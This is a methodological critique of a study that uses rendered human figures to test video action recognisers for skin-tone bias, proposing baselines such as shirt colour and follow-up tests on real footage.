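The paper's opening example is much more striking than its statistics. The recogniser labels a light-skinned figure's cartwheel "cartwheeling", but when the figure has darker skin, it labels the same movement "capoeira", an Afro-Brazilian martial art. In a second example, the label changes from "jumpstyle dancing" to "juggling soccer ball".

The first change may reflect a stereotype, or it may only look like one by chance. Three models, 21 pairs and 200 motions give 12,600 comparisons. If answers changed in a tenth of them, the team would have had 1,260 changes to choose from, and some would look meaningful by chance. The soccer example has no obvious link to skin colour.

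To test whether "capoeira" is associated with dark skin, the team could take every cartwheel that gets that label with only one of two textures. Without a bias, the darker figure would get the label in about half of these cases. If it did so in at least nine of ten separate motions, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because a result like that would occur only about 1% of the time without a bias. The paper doesn't report such a count.

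Such a bias would probably come from the training videos, if most people doing capoeira in Kinetics have darker skin than those turning cartwheels. Băltărețu tried to measure this with a program that classifies faces, but gave up because many faces were too small and blurred and many of the videos had disappeared from YouTube. When Kay and colleagues released Kinetics, they made a preliminary check of real clips and reported "very little clear bias" by age or race, but their check could have missed a difference between two particular labels.

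### The missing shirt

The study has no baseline for a change that shouldn't matter, such as shirt colour. Suppose changing the skin alters 15% of a recogniser's answers. If changing the shirt colour also alters 15%, the recogniser is unstable but not especially sensitive to skin, whereas if the shirt alters only 3%, skin has a particular effect. Even the pattern in the order of the pairs could arise without any link between skin and actions, because a greater contrast alters the pixels more.

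Clothing alone can mislead a recogniser. *ALBAR* (2025) notes that a model may label someone in a soccer jersey as playing soccer even when they are throwing a frisbee indoors. A plain shirt in two neutral colours would be a better baseline than a jersey. Băltărețu planned to test clothes, partly out of concern that a hoodie might lead to the label "robbing", but did not pursue it.

Ctrl-A-Bias may already contain a baseline. Where BEDLAM had fewer than ten motions for an action, Ctrl-A-Bias repeated a motion with a different clothing texture. If the body and garment stayed the same, those clips show the effect of changing only the clothing texture. A second baseline would compare two skin textures from the same category, such as two "asian" ones, to show how much of the effect comes from details other than skin tone.

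An earlier experiment in the thesis shows that it is easy to blame the wrong attribute for a model's errors. Băltărețu trained a small network on rendered red and blue cubes that either orbited or bounced. Its accuracy was 70% on five new videos of the same kind and 30% on five in which some cubes were green. The drop suggested colour bias, but accuracy rose considerably when she restricted the camera to a flat plane, and she concluded that changes of viewpoint had been the main problem.

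### Settings, light and realism

The choice of settings also affects the skin test. The team chose the camera and background for each action using clips with a single skin texture. With six settings and ten clips per action, a setting would be chosen partly because that texture happened to do well in it, so the other six textures would tend to score slightly lower even with an unbiased recogniser. Favourable settings could also hide a bias, because the figure's appearance has less effect on the result when the background strongly suggests the right answer. The team rendered all seven textures in all six settings, so they could repeat the analysis in the other five.

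The lighting was uniform, so it could not confound the comparison, but this also removed a likely source of unequal results. If a real camera sets its exposure for a sunlit street, a dark-skinned face or arm may lose detail that a lighter one keeps. Ctrl-A-Bias does not test for this effect, which would matter to someone installing a recogniser at a badly lit entrance.

The team suggest that limited realism may have hidden a bias. A recogniser that has linked an action to a certain kind of person may not apply that link when the person looks like a game character. Limited realism could also exaggerate bias, so some of the sensitivity to skin may exist only on rendered clips. For example, a recogniser that gives its top label 80% on real video might give its top two labels 21% and 20% on an unfamiliar rendered figure, and a tiny change anywhere in the picture could then reverse their order.

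### Why the team chose simulation

Băltărețu and her co-authors considered recorded and generated video before choosing BEDLAM. Recorded actors would have moved differently from one another, and the team doubted that a generative model would change only the skin, although they noted that Veo 3 produced few visible faults. A simulated scene also lets them add a new camera or background later without calling anyone back to a studio.

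Newer work on still images partly supports their doubt. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) uses an image editor to change only the race and gender cues in a person's face. Over 480 pairs of edited images, the average difference was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it, so the edits were clearly concentrated on the face. But if the face fills a tenth of the picture, the area outside it contributes more to the picture's average difference (0.9 × 0.022, or 0.020) than the face does (0.1 × 0.141, or 0.014). In video, the editor would also have to keep those stray changes from flickering.

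### Checking the result on real people

The nearest existing test on real footage, *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026), uses newer models. It tested four models that handle text, images, sound and video on clips from Casual Conversations v2, a collection of videos of 5,567 people in seven countries. The models picked the correct action from six options, such as walking, sitting or waving, 62 to 84% of the time.

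Accuracy varied little with skin tone, with standard deviations between groups below 2.3 percentage points. But Elobaid used only 20 clips per group, so each clip changed a group's accuracy by five percentage points. The six actions were also simple and, unlike capoeira, left little room for stereotypes.

A closer follow-up would film people with a range of skin tones performing Ctrl-A-Bias's 20 actions without objects, in the same few places, and run the same three recognisers on the footage. Individual differences in movement would no longer cancel out, so the test would need many people. If a recogniser is right about 60% of the time, it takes around 1,500 clips per group, each of a different person, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups. Filming everyone in each of two plain shirts would supply the missing baseline.

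An easier version would recolour the skin in existing real clips and, as a control, recolour the shirt by a similar amount. The movement and scenery would stay real, and the team could check frame by frame that nothing else had changed. If recolouring the skin changed more of the recognisers' answers than recolouring the shirt, BEDLAM's rendering could not be the cause. If both changed about the same number, the recognisers would have a problem with colour in general. Differences that appeared only among the filmed people would suggest causes that recolouring leaves out, such as exposure or the way people move.
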